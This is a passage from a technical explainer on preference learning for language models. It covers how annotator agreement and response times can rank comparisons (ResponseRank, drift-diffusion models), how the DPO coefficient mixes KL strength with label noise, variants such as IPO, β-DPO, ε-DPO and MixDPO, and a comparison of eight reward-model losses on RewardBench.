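The method doesn't need numbers for the strengths, but it still needs a scale for the noise. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a comparison with gap Δ₁ ranks above one with gap Δ₂ with probability σ(Δ₁ − Δ₂). This sets a second temperature to one, for errors in the order of the strengths, whether that order comes from agreement among experts or from response times. If the signal is mostly noise, the loss pulls the gaps in a list towards each other. For example, suppose we put pairs with a 90% preference into lists of two and order each list at random. The loss is then lowest at a gap of about 1.59 instead of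 2.20, so the model predicts a preference of 83%. Kaufmann and colleagues found that noise does more harm in longer lists, and they limited the lists to two comparisons when they used response times.

### A score that ignores the scale

Preference accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, and calibration changes with the overall scale of the rewards, so neither isolates how well a model has learned relative strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), which is the ordinary correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted reward gaps over random pairs of items. A score of 1 means the sizes match perfectly up to a linear rescaling, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

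If three pairs have true gaps of 1, 2 and 4, predictions of 3, 6 and 12 have a PDC of 1, while predictions of 2, 3 and 1 have a PDC of −0.65. The accuracy is 100% in both cases. Tripling every reward doesn't change the PDC, because it triples both the predicted gaps and their spread, and the correlation divides one by the other. This is appropriate because the overall scale of the gaps can't be inferred from choices. The PDC complements accuracy but can't replace it, because it ignores signs, and a model that ranked every pair backwards could still score 1.

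Computing the PDC requires the true rewards, which nobody has for real text. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a model with the standard loss on a large dataset and treating its rewards as the true ones when testing models trained on less data. That would build in the assumption that consistent choices mean strong preferences. A model that correctly gave a dangerous dose a wider reward gap than a spelling mistake would score lower.

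### Simulated annotators

The first experiments used simulated choices and response times, so the true rewards were known. Each run had only 50 training comparisons, split into five groups representing annotators of very different speeds. The table shows averages over 100 runs. "One list" is the same method without the grouping.

| Simulated data | Accuracy, standard loss | Accuracy, ResponseRank | Accuracy, one list | PDC, standard loss | PDC, ResponseRank |
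|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

ResponseRank matched the standard loss using 61% to 83% of the data. It helped least when response times were simulated with the drift-diffusion model, a psychological model of decisions, which produced the noisiest times. Reward models trained with the standard loss also learned a good deal about strength from choices alone, reaching a PDC of about 0.5.

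Grouping is essential when speeds differ this much. According to the paper's text, the version without groups scores slightly above the standard loss, but according to its tables, it scores several points below. When speeds did not differ, ResponseRank performed about equally with and without groups on the noise-free data. Shuffling the response times lowered accuracy to between 67% and 69%, which is worse than not using response times at all.

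### Agreement, grades and time on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, the human preference dataset that Cao and colleagues used to estimate annotators' reliability. Four people judged each of its roughly 10,000 pairs, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each annotator also said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset includes how long they took. For training, the team used one of the four labels, picked at random, as the pair's only label, and used the rest of the information only to rank the comparisons.

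The agreement score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other response, and divides by four. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.5. The score is therefore partly a graded label. The table gives results on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 runs.

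| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard loss) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |
| Stated strength (clear or slight) | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |

Inferring preference strength from annotator agreement improved the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, well beyond the margin of error of about one point on each average. It also matched the standard loss with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needs four annotations instead of one, so the method takes about 2.8 times as many annotations in total. A developer who pays for each label might do better to spend the money on new pairs.

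The extra labels alone don't explain the improvement. Training with the standard loss and using the agreement scores as soft targets, instead of a plain winner, raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant. This is good evidence that ranking the comparisons makes better use of the same information, at least on this dataset.

The gain of 0.6 points from stated strength is not significant either (p = 0.41). The test was weak, because strength had only two grades and most preferences were slight. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade, so the model was trained on them with the standard loss.

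Response times did no better than a random order. The recorded time includes reading both responses, grading them and writing justifications, so the choice itself may account for little of it. For a typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05.

On held-out MultiPref pairs, the ranking loss scored 72.2% even with a random order, while the standard loss scored 70.9% after three passes through the data and 74.2% after two. The ranking loss therefore seems to limit overfitting even when the order carries no information, which fits its tendency to make reward gaps more similar. This effect can't explain the gain from agreement, because the random order did much worse than the standard loss on RewardBench 2.

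A signal that is still partly informative can do harm. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the agreement scores, the version with full-length lists scored below the standard loss on RewardBench 2. The version with lists of two was much more robust.

The team also tested whether better reward models lead to better behaviour, using three simulated robots and a motorway-merging task. They ranked comparisons by the true difference in return, which is a much cleaner signal than a human could supply. The final return was higher with ResponseRank on HalfCheetah (5,345 against 5,084) but lower on Walker2d (2,364 against 2,532). With five runs per setting, most differences were within the margin of error. Nobody has yet shown that ResponseRank improves a language model's answers after reinforcement learning.

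### What a fast answer can reveal

Psychologists have good reasons to expect quick choices to reflect strong preferences. In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence, which starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap Δ. The person picks one option when the evidence reaches a barrier at b and the other when it reaches −b. A wider gap makes choices quicker and more consistent. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, and so chooses more slowly but makes fewer mistakes.

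The model gives simple formulas for both outcomes:

p = σ(2bΔ), mean decision time = (b/Δ) tanh(bΔ).

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from 0. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1/(2b), so caution acts as the rationality parameter. Choices alone can be used to estimate only the product of caution and the reward gap, so they can't distinguish the three cases in the table.

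| Barrier | Reward gap | Share choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.19 |

Decision times make it possible to separate the reward gap Δ from b. If each choice is scored as 1 or −1, the formulas give Δ/b for the average score divided by the average decision time. The log-odds are 2bΔ, so multiplying the two cancels b and leaves 2Δ². In the first row, the ratio is 0.25 and the log-odds are 2, so 2Δ² is 0.5 and Δ is 0.5.

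Response times help most in estimating the size of a reward gap when nearly all choices agree, because the choices then give little information about it. With a barrier of 1, people choose the higher-reward response more than 99.7% of the time at gaps of both 3 and 6, but the mean decision time is half as long at 6 as at 3.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used response times to find a person's favourite option within a limited total time. Their algorithm asks the person to compare options, estimates preferences from the ratio of average choice to average response time, and gradually drops the worst options. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then ran the algorithm on simulated versions of those people. On all three datasets, the algorithm's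 final pick was wrong less often when it used response times as well as choices. But the simulated people followed the same model the algorithm is based on, so the experiment shows how much response times would help if that model were right. Li, Zhang and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

Their estimator needs repeated answers to the same question, which preference datasets rarely have. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, remove that requirement with a loss that can train a neural reward model on one choice and one response time per pair. They prove that, for linear rewards, the variance of their estimate grows only linearly with the size of the rewards, while the variance of the standard estimate grows exponentially because the choices become almost deterministic.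 In a test with images, their loss clearly beat the standard one, but the response times were again simulated.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of people who want different things. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by a gap of 1 and 30% prefer B by a gap of 3. The average gap is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which favours B. But at a temperature of 1, 53% of choices go to A, so the standard loss ranks A higher. The drift-diffusion model predicts that B's supporters take about a third less time to answer, and the estimator gives quick choices more weight.

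They tested it on real response times from 98 people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of the estimate was off by about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 for the standard loss. Both errors are small, and the task was far simpler than comparing two long chatbot answers, but real response times are better evidence than simulated ones.

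### What agreement and speed cannot separate

Annotators can disagree because the reward gap is narrow or because the temperature is high, and ResponseRank treats both cases as weak preferences when it ranks by agreement. Four annotators will be unanimous 96% of the time about the email without the spelling mistake, but only 16% of the time about the answer with the correct dose. ResponseRank therefore tends to rank the email preference as stronger, as if correct spelling mattered more than the correct dose.

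Conflicting values or unsettled views can lower agreement too, so the score also depends on who is on the panel. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, excluding the highly inconsistent annotators reversed some verdicts on harm and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

A developer could reduce the problem by ranking medical comparisons only against other medical comparisons that are equally hard to judge. The comparison about the dose would then never be ranked against the one about the spelling mistake. But the developer would need to know which comparisons are equally hard, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not group comparisons when they used agreement.

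Response times can separate the reward gap from caution, but only if people are equally cautious or the developer can estimate each person's caution. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same barrier, or level of caution, which they equate with a common temperature in the Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption, a hasty annotator's quick answers look like strong preferences. ResponseRank avoids this error by ranking each annotator's comparisons separately, provided the annotator's caution stays the same from one comparison to the next.

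Response times also can't distinguish a narrow gap from noisy evidence. The formulas above assume that the evidence fluctuates by a standard amount per unit of time. Multiplying the gap, the barrier and the size of the fluctuations by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times, just as scaling the rewards and the temperature together leaves the choices unchanged. If the evidence about the dose is four times as noisy as assumed, a true gap of 2 looks like a gap of 0.5. The model may also describe such a pair poorly, since an annotator who overlooks the wrong dose can quickly choose the dangerous answer.

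## Direct preference optimisation: noise and the KL penalty in one coefficient

The methods described so far change the sizes of reward gaps, and those sizes affect a language model only once it trains on the rewards. For a given prompt, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − λ KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model that training starts from, and λ is the KL coefficient.

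### The best policy for a given reward

Written out, this objective is a sum over all possible responses y:

Σ π(y) [r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −λ Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ))).

The right-hand side would be −λ times a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ) added up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, makes them do so, and only adds a constant to the objective. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is

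π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and then normalises. The normalising constant Z cancels when we compare two responses, so the odds of one against the other change by a factor of e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. A difference of 2 at λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. If the starting model wrote the worse response ten times as often as the better one, the trained model would write the better one about 5.5 times as often as the worse one.

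Multiplying every reward by c turns the exponent into cr/λ, which is the same as dividing λ by c, so a wrong global temperature does little harm. If annotators have a temperature of 4, training with the standard loss gives a reward gap of 0.5 instead of 2, and lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.125 restores the factor of e⁴ ≈ 55.

### What λ can and cannot correct

Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the scale. In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and doubling every score doesn't change which response that is. But the scale matters when a developer copies λ from another project. With the learned gap of 0.5 and λ still at 0.5, the odds change by a factor of only 2.7.

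Adding several rewards is riskier, because each one can have its own scale. Suppose response A scores 2 higher than B on a helpfulness model and 1.5 lower on a safety model, so A's total is 0.5 higher. If the people who labelled helpfulness had twice the temperature, the learned helpfulness gap would be 1 and B's total would be 0.5 higher. No value of λ would restore A's lead, and best-of-n sampling would also pick B over A.

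Unequal noise causes a similar problem within a single reward. In the earlier case where judges of poetry have four times the temperature of judges of code, a true gap of 2 stays at 2 between programs but shrinks to 0.5 between poems. At λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better program by 55 and of the better poem by 2.7. Lowering λ to 0.125 raises the poem's multiplier to 55, but it also raises the program's to e¹⁶, almost nine million.

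A separate λ for each kind of prompt would solve that, if the developer knew the temperatures. It wouldn't help when noise differs between responses to the same prompt. In the earlier three-response example, unequal noise gave y1 a learned reward of 0.5 and y2 a learned reward of 1, although their true rewards were 2 and 1. Every positive λ then shifts the policy from y1 towards y2.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

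In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues read the formula for the best policy backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ ln Z.

Computing Z would take a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l:

Δ = λh, with h = ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

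The shift h measures how far the policy has moved on this pair. Training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by e^h. Putting λh in place of Δ in the tempered loss, −log σ(Δ/T), gives

−log σ(κh), with κ = λ/T.

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. They set T to one, as in the standard loss, so their coefficient is λ. Most papers call it β, which is why some methods have names such as β-DPO.

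*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives the general form λ/T and points out that preference data can't separate λ from T. A developer who raises κ from 0.1 to 0.2 might want twice as strong a KL penalty with the same annotators, or might believe that the annotators are half as noisy. The loss and the resulting policy are the same in both cases. Two-step RLHF has the same ambiguity less visibly, because the learned reward is r/T, so the λ that a developer applies to it is also a ratio of the strength of the KL penalty to the noise.

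If a share p of people prefer A, the best-fitting shift is ln(p/(1 − p))/κ. For a 90% preference at κ = 0.1, a common default, the shift is about 22, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion. The change per token (a word or part of a word) can still be small, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If A and B are each 200 tokens long, raising each token's probability by about 6% in A and lowering it by about 5% in B is enough.

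### The coefficient also changes the speed

Papers disagree about what a large κ does. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) say that low values make updates aggressive and high values make them conservative. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger κ as stronger pressure from the preferences. Each description is right about part of the training run, because κ determines both how far the policy should move and how strongly each label pushes it.

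The size of the loss's slope with respect to h is κσ(−κh). The table gives it for two coefficients.

| Shift h so far | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.00002 |
| Best shift for a 90% preference | 44 | 4.4 |

The larger coefficient makes the initial gradient ten times as large, but it also puts the optimum much closer to the reference policy. If training stops early, the smaller coefficient can therefore leave the policy closer to the reference, even though a weaker KL penalty should let it move further away.

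Kruzhilov observed this when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at a fixed learning rate with plain gradient descent. The final KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at κ = 0.002 and 0.54 at κ = 0.01, as the usual reading predicts. But at still smaller coefficients, the model hardly moved. A simple threshold model explains this pattern. If training effectively stops once the slope falls below some small number t, the policy reaches a shift of ln(κ/t − 1)/κ, which is zero at κ = 2t, peaks near κ = 4.6t and then declines. AdamW, a version of Adam, hides much of the effect except when κ is very small.

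The loss depends on κ and h only through their product, so it is a poor measure of how far training has moved the model from the reference. Kruzhilov trained one model with κ = 0.01 and another with κ = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference in KL divergence, and their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

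Dividing the loss by κ removes the extra factor from the slope, just as multiplying by T did for the tempered loss, and doesn't change the best policy. With matching learning rates, the two versions of the loss trained similar models, and Kruzhilov doesn't present the rescaled version as better than well-tuned DPO. The advantage of rescaling is that a developer can change κ without also changing the step size.

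κ still matters after the learning rate is retuned. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) found that high values of κ made training more stable, while low values could reach a higher peak accuracy, even with the learning rate tuned for each value.

### IPO's bounded target

DPO has the same problem with unanimous labels as the standard loss. If every label favours A, the best shift is infinite, and the best policy never writes B, however large λ is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the KL penalty weakens in this way as preferences approach certainty. Most preference data have this problem because most pairs are labelled only once, which makes their labels unanimous by default.

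Azar and colleagues suggest that two-step RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its reward differences finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although stopping training early helps.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to the log-odds of the preference probability, which have no upper limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself instead. It maximises the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one drawn from the model that produced the data, minus the usual KL penalty. This probability is the reward and lies between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 1.

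Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, the starting model writes each half the time, and people always prefer A. Against a random response from that model, A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%, counting a match between identical responses as half a win. The gap between these win rates is 0.5, so the best policy writes A with probability σ(0.5/λ), which is 99% at λ = 0.1, 62% at λ = 1 and 51% at λ = 10. Under DPO, the best policy writes A 100% of the time at all three values.

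In practice, IPO trains on the squared error (h − 1/(2λ))². At λ = 0.1 the target for the shift h is 5, and training reduces any larger shift. If people disagree about a pair, some labels have a target of 5 and the others −5, so the best shift for the pair is the average target across its labels.

| Share who prefer A | Best shift, DPO (κ = 0.1) | Best shift, IPO (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
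| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

IPO still treats higher agreement as a stronger preference, but the resulting difference in shift is smaller here. The email without a spelling mistake (99% agreement) gets 4.9 times the shift of the answer with the correct dose (60%), compared with 11 times under DPO.

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on toy problems with three or four responses. When the data contained one comparison of each pair and response A won both of its comparisons, DPO ended up always choosing A for every λ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when λ was large.

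Another of their examples, with four responses, is harder to interpret. The first response beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time, while the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that DPO picks the first and IPO the fourth at λ = 0.1. But when every pair is equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total share of wins, so it also ranks the fourth highest. The difference may therefore come from sampling or incomplete training rather than the losses.

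A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can fit a pair perfectly and still leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. If the rejected response is ahead by 8 in log-odds under the starting model, for example, a shift of 5 leaves it ahead by 3.

### Coefficients set by batch

If a label looks unreliable, the two meanings of κ = λ/T lead to opposite adjustments. Accounting for noise in the label means raising T, which lowers κ, whereas keeping the policy near the reference on that pair means raising λ, which raises κ.

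The noise temperature T is easier to vary by pair than the KL coefficient λ, because T only describes how people made a particular choice. λ defines the best policy for the whole prompt, so if two comparisons of the same responses have different λs, generally no single policy is best for both.

Wu and colleagues designed β-DPO to adjust the KL penalty to the quality of the data. They regard pairs with a wide implicit reward gap as uninformative and prone to cause overfitting, so they want cautious updates on those pairs. In a preliminary test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a small model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with ones from a weak model, which widened the difference in quality, a higher β helped.

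For each batch of pairs, β-DPO sets

κ = κ₀ [1 + a(M − M₀)],

where κ₀ is the default coefficient, M is the batch's average implicit reward gap, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and a, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the adjustment. The method also drops a fifth of each batch at random, with the pairs whose gaps are far from average most likely to go.

| Win rate on Anthropic's data | 410M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
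|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, κ = 0.1 | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| Varying κ only | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Varying κ and dropping pairs | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

Varying the coefficient alone added one point or less for the two smaller models. This isn't surprising, because batch averages don't differ much. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the average of 64 random pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.125, and κ typically changes by at most about 12%.

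Wu and colleagues also tried a separate coefficient for each pair, which did worse. On a mixture of 40% wide-gap and 60% narrow-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 34.9% with the coefficient set per batch and 16.8% with it set per pair. They blame outliers, but the formula may also contribute. Unless the code prevents it, a pair whose gap is more than 1/a below average gets a negative coefficient, which trains the model towards the rejected response.

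### Coefficients set by pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, also aim to adjust the KL penalty, but separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates without extra training whether a model trained with a slightly smaller or larger coefficient would separate the two responses more clearly. It imitates a smaller coefficient by exaggerating the current policy's differences from the reference by a small fraction ε, and a larger one by shrinking them. If separation improves steadily in one direction, the method moves the pair's coefficient slightly that way. The average coefficient over the batch becomes the starting point for the next step.

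Lee and colleagues found that this tends to raise κ for pairs with narrow implicit gaps, where β-DPO would lower it. They attribute the benefit to the larger gradient that a higher coefficient gives to confusing pairs. This explanation concerns the gradient's size more than staying near the reference. The table compares the methods on two benchmarks, and the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers.

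| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| IPO | 20.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| β-DPO | not listed | 43.4% | not listed |
| ε-DPO | 35.6% | 46.4% | 36.7% |

ε-DPO's lead over DPO is large on AlpacaEval 2, where the win rates correct for length, but on Arena-Hard the Mistral model gained less than a point (17.2% against 16.3%). IPO did worse than DPO in all three columns, though it scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, so fixing the problem with certain preferences doesn't guarantee better answers.

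Comparisons of these results across papers are unreliable. Wu and colleagues say they used the same settings, but measured 21.0% for DPO on Mistral instead of 26.8%. That 5.8-point difference is more than twice the gain they report for β-DPO on that model, from 21.0% to 23.6%.

The motive in *SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to noise and preference strength. Before training, three language models, each with three prompts, grade how large the difference between two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right. Both grades run from 0 to 1, and the coefficient κ is 0.03 plus 0.27 times their product. A pair that differs by a clear factual error, graded 0.9 on both, gets κ = 0.25, while a pair that differs on a doubtful matter of style, graded 0.2 and 0.5, gets 0.057.

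The factual-error pair starts with more than four times the gradient of the style pair. But if 90% of people agreed on each pair, the optimal shift would be only 8.8 for the factual-error pair, compared with 39 for the style pair. The method can therefore emphasise strong preferences only while training is far from its optimum. Ada-DPO, which also tries to emphasise clear preferences, in effect gives them a lower coefficient and multiplies the loss by a factor that cancels the resulting reduction in gradient.

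He and colleagues prove that varying κ differs from weighting the loss, because κ also changes how quickly the gradient shrinks as h grows. On 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback, their method had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO with a tuned global coefficient on two of four models. That is roughly a tie, but their method spares developers a separate coefficient search for each model.

Other methods divide the coefficient further. *AdaDPO* uses separate coefficients to balance the gradients on the two responses, a purpose unrelated to noise or strength. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies the KL penalty from token to token, so that the policy can depart further from the reference at some positions than at others. Part of DPO's derivation then no longer holds, because the normalising constants generally do not cancel between the two responses.

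### Learning a distribution of coefficients

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) treat the coefficient κ as random, drawn separately for each comparison from a learned distribution. They call it preference strength but define it as how sharply a choice responds to a reward difference, which makes it a rationality parameter. The loss is the negative log of the average of σ(κh) over the distribution.

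Averaging over κ raises the predicted probability of disagreement at wide gaps. If κ is 0.02 half the time and 0.18 the other half, a shift of 50 predicts 87% agreement, while a constant κ of 0.1 predicts 99%. But all pairs share the same distribution of κ, so the loss is again one curve applied to every pair. It can allow for a mixture of careful and careless choices, but it doesn't identify which are which.

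Imai and colleagues compared log-normal and gamma distributions with DPO at κ = 0.1. Each score is a win rate against the same model before preference training, as judged by a language model.

| Data and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
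| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gains on PRISM, which collects opinions from a deliberately diverse group, fit the idea that a spread of coefficients helps when annotators vary. But the gamma version's losses of 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's data count against the claim that the method preserves overall performance. With 425 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of a little over two points, so most of the smaller differences are weak evidence.

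The method also learns the average coefficient, while the DPO baseline stays at 0.1, so some of the gain may come from a better average rather than from the spread. The average has no fixed meaning, because doubling every κ and halving every h leaves the loss unchanged. Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset, and report that it was lower on Anthropic's data. But the average was also lower there, and halving every coefficient cuts the variance to a quarter without changing their relative differences. Dividing the standard deviation by the average would give a fairer comparison.

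## Eight losses compared, and the view that only order matters

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, as a reward model with eight different losses, using about 80,000 preference pairs, and tested the results on RewardBench. They concluded that the alternatives did not beat the standard loss, whereas most papers that replace it report that their replacement does.

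| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Standard with a temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
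| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Separate cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The standard loss has the highest average, although it doesn't come first in any single category.

### What each loss does to easy and hard pairs

Seven of the eight losses depend only on the reward gap Δ. The next table shows how strongly each one pushes the model to widen the gap, and which gap fits best when 60% or 90% of people prefer the same response. The illustrative settings are a temperature of 2, a focal exponent of 2, a margin of 1 and a tempered-log parameter t of −1.

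| Loss | Push at Δ = −4 | Push at −0.5 | Push at 0.5 | Push at 2 | Best gap, 60% | Best gap, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| With a temperature | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 4.39 |
| Focal | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Focal with penalty | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
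| Tempered log | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | no limit | no limit |
| Margin squared error | 10 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Focal loss comes from image classification, where it keeps the many easy examples from outweighing the hard ones. With p = σ(Δ), it multiplies the standard loss by (1 − p)^γ, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 2 has almost no influence. It also makes the model underconfident. A 90% preference gets a gap of 0.82, which corresponds to 69% under the Bradley-Terry formula.

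The version with a penalty leaves the standard loss unchanged for wrongly ranked pairs. For correctly ranked pairs, it multiplies the loss by (2(1 − p))^γ, which is 2^γ times the focal weight. The push therefore jumps from 0.5 just below a tie to 1.19 just above it, which drives the model away from near-ties.

The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), has a constant gradient until the gap Δ reaches the margin m, and zero gradient after that. If more than half of people prefer a response, the gap that minimizes the expected loss is m, however large the majority. The email without a spelling mistake and the answer with the correct dose would therefore get the same gap.

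Margin squared error, (Δ − m)², has the same form as IPO's loss. It penalizes any gap wider than m, so easy pairs keep training the model in the wrong direction, towards a smaller gap.

The tempered log, (1 − p^(1−t))/(1 − t), does nearly the opposite of focal loss. With t = −1 the loss never exceeds one half, and a badly misranked pair has almost no effect on training, as if its label were a mistake. This may explain the low score on Chat Hard, whose pairs are designed to be difficult. Even when people split 60 to 40, widening the reward gap in the majority's favour always lowers the average loss, so the tempered log also rewards certainty.

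Separate cross-entropy, −log σ(r_w) − log(1 − σ(r_l)), scores the preferred response and the rejected one independently. Rewards of 1 and −1 differ by 2, as do rewards of 5 and 3, but the first pair gives a loss of 0.63 and the second a loss of 3.06. Training therefore pushes the reward of every preferred response above zero and that of every rejected one below zero, whatever the prompt. This suits safety better than chat, because refusing a harmful request is good in itself, while a decent chat answer can be rejected in favor of an excellent one. The scores of 94.0 on Safety and 74.9 on Chat fit this explanation.

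### Tenths of a point on one benchmark

The top five losses score within half a point of each other, which is about the size of the sampling error. The standard loss leads the tempered version by 1.5 points in the Chat category, but that category has only 358 pairs, so the lead comes from about five of them. The tempered version is slightly ahead in the other three categories.

A near-tie between those two is expected in theory, because a global temperature mainly rescales the rewards and accuracy doesn't depend on their scale. The hinge result is more informative, because that loss discards all information about how strongly people agree, yet it scores only half a point lower. A reward model that learns preference strength can therefore get nearly the same RewardBench accuracy as one that learns only order.

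The dataset also contained little of the noise that most of the alternatives are designed to handle. Another reward model had labelled 73% of the pairs by taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses, and people had labelled only about 17%. A comparison on these data therefore can't show how well the losses work when annotators disagree.

Liu and colleagues also found that 5,402 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark. When they removed most of these and retrained with the standard loss, the score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, though it would be expected to fall if the overlap had been inflating it. They suspect that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's. Removing them changed the score as much as switching from the fifth-best loss to the best. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since the same model scored 88.1 when trained on a popular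 mixture of 700,000 pairs.

This result is good evidence that a developer with clean labels won't gain much accuracy from these seven alternatives, but weak evidence that the standard loss is better than the four closest to it.

### Later comparisons

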